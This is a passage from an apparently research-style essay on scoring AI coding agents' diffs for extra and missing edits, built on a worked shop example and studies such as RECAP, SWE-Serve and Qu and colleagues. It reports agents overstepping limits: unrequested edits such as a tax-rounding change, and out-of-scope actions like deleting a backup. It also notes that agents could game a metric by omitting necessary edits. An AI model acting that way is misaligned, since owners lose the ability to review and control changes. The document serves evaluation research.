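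A study of bug fixes alone gives less support to the idea that extra edits cause rejection. Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026), in *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, looked at 306 rejected fixes by four agents and identified 14 reasons. Neither size nor unrelated edits was among them. Seventeen fixes were incorrect or incomplete, and two more left out important functionality, so maintainers objected more often to fixes that did too little or the wrong thing than to extra edits. They turned down three others because the bug was too minor, which suggests that even a correct fix isn't always wanted. Still, 151 of the 306 rejections had no clear reason, and some of those fixes may have contained extra edits that nobody mentioned.

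These studies support keeping changes focused as a courtesy to reviewers, but they don't show that a two-line addition like E14 would get a pull request rejected. The stronger objection to E14 is that the owner may approve it without noticing it.

### The verdict on E14

The metric should flag both lines of E14 as a discretionary addition. The shop's owner didn't ask for the fix, no project rule allowed it, and the currency change works without it. The owner may still keep it. An agent that reported the bug without fixing it would have had no missing edit, because the request didn't require the fix.

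The verdict would be different if the owner had asked for the shop to start charging in yen. Yen have no cents and `sales_tax` calculates in hundredths, so the function would have had to change. The agent would have been rewriting both lines anyway, and would have had to choose between rounding fractions of a yen and cutting them off. Either choice should be acceptable under the metric for yen. The old behaviour could have stayed as it was for dollars, so a change from $1.30 to $1.31 would still need the owner's approval.

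## Scoring a whole diff for extra and missing edits

The shop's fourteen edits all have verdicts now, but those verdicts came from several tests. To score a whole diff, an evaluator has to apply the tests in a fixed order, because a mistake in an early step affects the later ones.

### The procedure

The evaluator needs the request, the diff and the original repository, including its tests, rules and tool settings from before the agent started.

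1. Run the oracle on the finished code, using the old tests with only the updates that the request requires. If it fails, find out why before going further.
2. Split the diff into units, each with a single cause.
3. Run each tool on the original files and on the changed ones, and label as drift whatever the tool would have changed anyway.
4. Mark the edits that carry out the request.
5. Trace the forced edits from the requested ones. Then revert everything untraced together and rerun the oracle, in case the tracing missed a link.
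6. Add the edits that the project's rules or the accuracy of existing text require because of the edits accepted so far.
7. Flag the rest, and attach a note to any accepted edit that follows from an optional choice by the agent.
8. Search for consequential edits that the agent failed to make.

The evaluator has to make any missing edits before testing the others because the removal test works only on code that passes. If the agent had forgotten E4, the type check would fail with or without the null check in E13, and E13 would count as necessary. Goel and colleagues avoided this problem by studying only patches that passed, but a metric for everyday work must also cover patches that fail.

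In the second step, grouping changed lines by cause gives the shop's diff 16 units. E10 becomes E10a, the 9 lines for the new library, and E10b, the 32 unrelated version bumps. E12 becomes E12a, the 2 lines that changed because a call grew longer, and E12b, the 36 lines of old formatting. Splitting the diff into unbroken blocks of changed lines wouldn't work well here. It would merge E3 with the two lines of E12 that the formatter changed around it. It would also divide the old formatting in `invoice.py` into a separate unit for each place it appears, and those units could outnumber all the others.

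Removing drift early also saves work. The shop's drift is 68 lines, so the evaluator has to trace and judge only the other 46.

### The score for the shop's diff

| Verdict | Units | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Requested | E1 | 6 |
| Forced | E2–E6, E11 | 10 |
| Forced, with a note about the choice of library | E9, E10a | 10 |
| Expected | E7, E8, E12a | 13 |
| Tool drift | E10b, E12b | 68 |
| Discretionary addition | E13, E14 | 7 |

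The metric passes ten units (29 lines) and flags the other six (85 lines) for the reviewer. The flagged lines include 10 that follow from the choice of library, 68 of drift, and 7 from E13 and E14. The six flagged units make up 37.5% of the units and contain 75% of the lines. Under the literal rule, which allowed only edits inside `format_price`, 95% of the lines were out of scope.

E9 and E10a are on the list but should not count against the agent, because they are consequential edits and the note on them only informs the reviewer. The import in E5 follows from the same choice, but it has no note because a second one about the same library would add nothing. If the two noted units are not counted as flagged, the flagged share is 25% by unit (4 of 16) and 66% by line (75 of 114). An evaluator who wants to hold agents accountable for every avoidable library can use a strict count, which treats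 the noted units as flagged and gives the higher figures.

Most of the difference between the unit and line figures comes from drift. Without drift, E13 and E14 make up 2 of 14 units (14%) and 7 of 46 lines (15%). A metric should therefore report drift separately, since a large amount usually means the agent ran the wrong command, not that it added work of its own. It should also list the flagged edits, because the owner can't learn from a percentage that E14 changes what customers pay.

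Evaluators could reasonably disagree about some of the verdicts. E7, the new test, is expected only because the shop already tested `format_price`, and an evaluator who rejected that argument would flag it too, raising the number of flagged units from four to five. If the evidence doesn't settle such a case, the evaluator can report a range, here 25% to 31% of the units, which is more honest than a single figure that depends on an unstated judgement.

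### Leaving out a caller and a documentation fix

Suppose the agent makes the same diff but leaves out E4 (the call in the monthly sales report) and E8 (the correction to the reference page). The report now crashes, and the page gives the wrong signature.

A diff's *precision* is the share of its units that the metric accepts, and its *recall* is the share of the necessary consequential edits that the agent made. The shop's full diff has eleven consequential edits, or nine under the strict count, which leaves out E9 and E10a.

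| | Full diff | Without E4 and E8 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged units | 4 | 4 |
| Precision | 12/16 (75%) | 10/14 (71%) |
| Recall | 11/11 (100%) | 9/11 (82%) |
| Precision, strict count | 10/16 (63%) | 8/14 (57%) |
| Recall, strict count | 9/9 (100%) | 7/9 (78%) |

A score that only counts flagged units is the same for both diffs. The literal rule rates the broken diff slightly better, because the number of lines outside `format_price` falls from 108 to 104. Precision falls only because the diff already contained surplus, which now makes up a larger share of it. If the agent had added nothing unnecessary, precision would be 100% with or without E4 and E8.

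A different omission raises precision. If the agent skips E3, the call in `invoice.py`, it has no reason to run the formatter on that file, so it doesn't make E12a or E12b either. Precision rises from 12/16 (75%) to 10/13 (77%), and the flagged share of lines falls from 66% to 52%. A metric that counted only extra edits would therefore improve, even though the shop can no longer print an invoice. Recall falls to 9/11 because E3 and its formatting are missing.

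An agent trained on a score that penalizes only extra edits could learn to leave out edits that the requested change makes necessary, because leaving them out avoids the risk of having them wrongly flagged as extra.

Recall is harder to measure than precision, because the evaluator has to find edits that aren't in the diff. The type check reports the missing E4, and a text search for `format_price` finds the outdated reference page. Rerunning the generators and the package manager reveals stale stubs and lockfiles. Measured recall is still likely to be too high, because evaluators can overlook missing edits. For example, the shop's help page never names the function, so a missing edit there is counted only if someone thinks to check the page.

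Combining precision and recall into one number would make the scores easier to rank, but a diff with few extra edits could then score well even if a missing edit crashed a sales report. It seems better to publish both scores, with lists of the flagged and missing edits.

### Asking the agent to audit its own diff

The procedure takes a lot of work, so it would help if agents could find their own surplus edits. Goel and colleagues tested this by showing models their finished patches and the original bug reports, and asking them to justify every block of changes and drop any they couldn't justify. When a model was no longer available, a related one reviewed its patches. They also tried *pruning*, in which a program reverts one unit of the patch at a time and leaves it reverted if the tests still pass.

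| | Self-audit | Pruning with the agent's tests | Pruning with the agent's and existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,495 |
| Share of dropped code units that were unneeded | 65.7% | 39.6% | 46.3% |
| Share of unneeded code units found | 35.5% | 66.5% | 67.3% |
| Patches that still pass | 98.2% | 86.6% | 89.1% |

The second and third rows show precision and recall for finding unneeded code, not for the diff itself. A self-audit with 35.5% recall misses almost two-thirds of the unneeded code.

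The audits were much better than chance. The models dropped 1,238 code units, of which 813 (about 66%) were unneeded. If they had dropped units at random, only about 17% would have been unneeded, the same share as in the code overall. The models missed another 1,478 unneeded units.

These figures use agreement with the developer's program as the standard for whether code is needed. If need is judged only by the task's tests, the audit's precision on the same 1,238 drops is 78.5%. If any change in behaviour makes a unit needed, precision is 16.4%, because very little code then counts as unneeded.

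The models did respond to something close to scope. Among the units that the tests didn't need, they dropped 40.5% of those that added behaviour the developer's program lacked and 14.7% of those whose behaviour the program also had. They dropped 2.6% of the units that the tests needed.

In a self-audit, the owner's agent might still keep E14, the rounding fix. It could truthfully justify the fix by saying that the shop was undercharging tax, although nobody had asked for it. A stricter audit could require the agent to name, for each block, either the part of the request it serves or the accepted edit that makes it necessary.

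### Letting the tests decide

Pruning finds nearly twice as much of the unneeded code as the self-audit, but more than half of what it removes is needed. About one in nine patches that had solved their task no longer solved it after pruning. That is a lot of damage for a tidier diff, especially since the user wouldn't have the task's hidden tests and might not notice it.

The mistakes come from assuming that the available tests correctly show which edits are needed. In the shop example, pruning would revert E4 because no test runs it. It would also keep the unrequested rename of `load` to `loadSettings` from the earlier Java example, because it reverts only one unit at a time.

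The two methods also ran on different sets of patches, so their results in the table aren't directly comparable. Pruning needs a test command that runs on its own and passes repeatedly, and only 2,495 of 6,724 patches had one. For the others, an evaluator would have to supply the tests.

Stopping the agent earlier barely reduces the share of unneeded code. Goel and colleagues took 3,031 patches that agents had continued to edit after their own tests first passed, and restored each patch to its state when those tests first passed. The average share of needed code rose only from 70% to 71%, because most of the unneeded code had already been written by then.

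Nobody has yet checked whether human reviewers would remove the same units. Goel and colleagues prepared 80 units for people to label, but no people have labelled any. Two language models agreed on 72 of the 80, which is weak evidence of what a maintainer would want, particularly because both models also wrote some of the patches in the study.

### Rewriting patches to be shorter

Luo and colleagues trained a model called RECAP to rewrite finished patches, starting from an open model with 27 billion parameters and using 5,540 examples. Many of the examples paired a developer's concise patch with a version that another model had deliberately padded. Others paired a bug fix with a commit that mixed the fix with unrelated work.

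Luo and colleagues attached RECAP to four repair systems and tested them on SWE-bench Verified. On average, the systems' patches changed 242% more lines than the developers' patches without RECAP, and 4% more with it. Much of that drop came from SWE-agent, whose patches changed 691% more lines than the developers' before RECAP was attached. For the other three systems, the average went from 93% more lines to 3% fewer.

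The four systems together solved 1,328 tasks with RECAP, up from 1,300 without it. RECAP repaired 121 patches that had failed but broke 93 that had worked, and the net gain doesn't help users whose working patches it broke. A safer mode keeps the original patch unless the rewritten one passes the tests. This mode broke nothing, and its patches were still only 19% longer than developers' on average. However, it used the benchmark's own tests, and a user with a new request normally has no such tests.

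The training results show why brevity alone is a poor goal. The first stage trained the model to imitate concise patches, which taught it to shorten patches but not when to stop shortening them. After this stage, the systems solved an average of 276 tasks each, compared with 293 for the same base model with no special training. A second stage, which contrasted developers' concise patches with the model's own longer attempts, raised the average to 332.

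RECAP's evaluation uses the benchmark's tests to judge correctness and the developer's patch to judge length, but neither measures scope. In one example, RECAP replaced four nearly identical `if` blocks with a loop that did the same thing. The patch became shorter and probably easier to review, but it matched the request no better.

Comparing lengths can also reward the removal of expected edits. The developers' patches leave out their tests, so any test an agent adds makes its patch look too long. If RECAP deleted E7 from the shop's diff, the length score would improve and the old tests would still pass.

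### Measuring in both directions against a reference

These methods all look for extra edits. *SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) also measures what agents left out. Its benchmark has 53 tasks from SGLang, an open-source system for serving language models, each with a reference patch based on changes that the project accepted. The paper matches each agent's patch to the reference patch, file by file, and counts missing and extra files, changed functions or classes, and lines of production code.

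| Median lines, compared with the reference | Missing | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, patches that passed | 64 | 82 |
| Claude Opus 5, patches that failed | 356 | 156.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, patches that passed | 55.5 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, patches that failed | 709 | 196 |

For all eleven models, failed patches had more missing lines than successful ones. This is consistent with agents often failing because they left out part of the work, but the failed and successful patches came from different tasks. Harder tasks may have longer reference patches, so an agent can miss more lines. Williams and colleagues point this out, call the counts coarse indicators and leave them out of the benchmark's score.

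The successful patches passed every hidden test, yet they had a median of 56 to 139 missing lines, depending on the model. The agents had probably written some of the same behaviour in fewer lines or in other files, so a shortfall in lines alone does not prove that an edit is missing.

The measure would work fairly well for E4. If the reference patch updated the sales report and the agent's didn't, the comparison would show one missing line and one missing file. The measure would ignore E8, because documentation isn't production code. Extra lines can still offset missing ones within a single file, though this is less likely when matching by file than when comparing totals for the whole patch.

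The larger obstacle is that the shop has no reference patch. If it had one that didn't use the formatting library, the comparison would count the library as extra work.

### How the wording of the request affects the score

Any scope score also depends on what the prompt tells the agent. Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 tasks, each in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. With GLM-4.6, Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of tasks when the prompt included that statement and 17.1% when it didn't. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%.

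If an evaluator tells the shop's agent that it may change `format_price`, its callers, their tests and the reference page, the agent can avoid E13 and E14 by following the list. The resulting score is then little evidence of what the agent would do if given only the owner's single sentence.

The 17.1% isn't a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. On a larger set of tasks that also varied the prompt style and folder contents, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. On the small set, another model's rate without the statement was 21.1% in one run and 6.6% in another. The direction of the effect was the same throughout, which is enough to justify the warning.

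The rates aren't comparable with the flagged shares for the shop either, because they count runs with at least one forbidden action, such as deleting a backup. An automatic judge decided which runs had one. When a person checked 50 runs, the judge had caught every violation, but 24% of the violations it reported were false positives. All the false positives came from one kind of task, so the fault should be easy to correct.

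The coding agent, the program that runs the model, also made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, which asks before it continues. Goel and colleagues found almost no difference between coding agents in the share of needed code, perhaps because asking for permission is more likely to prevent a deletion than to prevent an extra null check. Anyone publishing a score should therefore name the coding agent as well as the model.

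An evaluator who wants to test whether an agent can work out the scope for itself should give it the owner's request unchanged and use the list of acceptable edits only for scoring. An owner who just wants the currency change has no reason to withhold information about the scope, and can tell the agent to report other bugs without fixing them.
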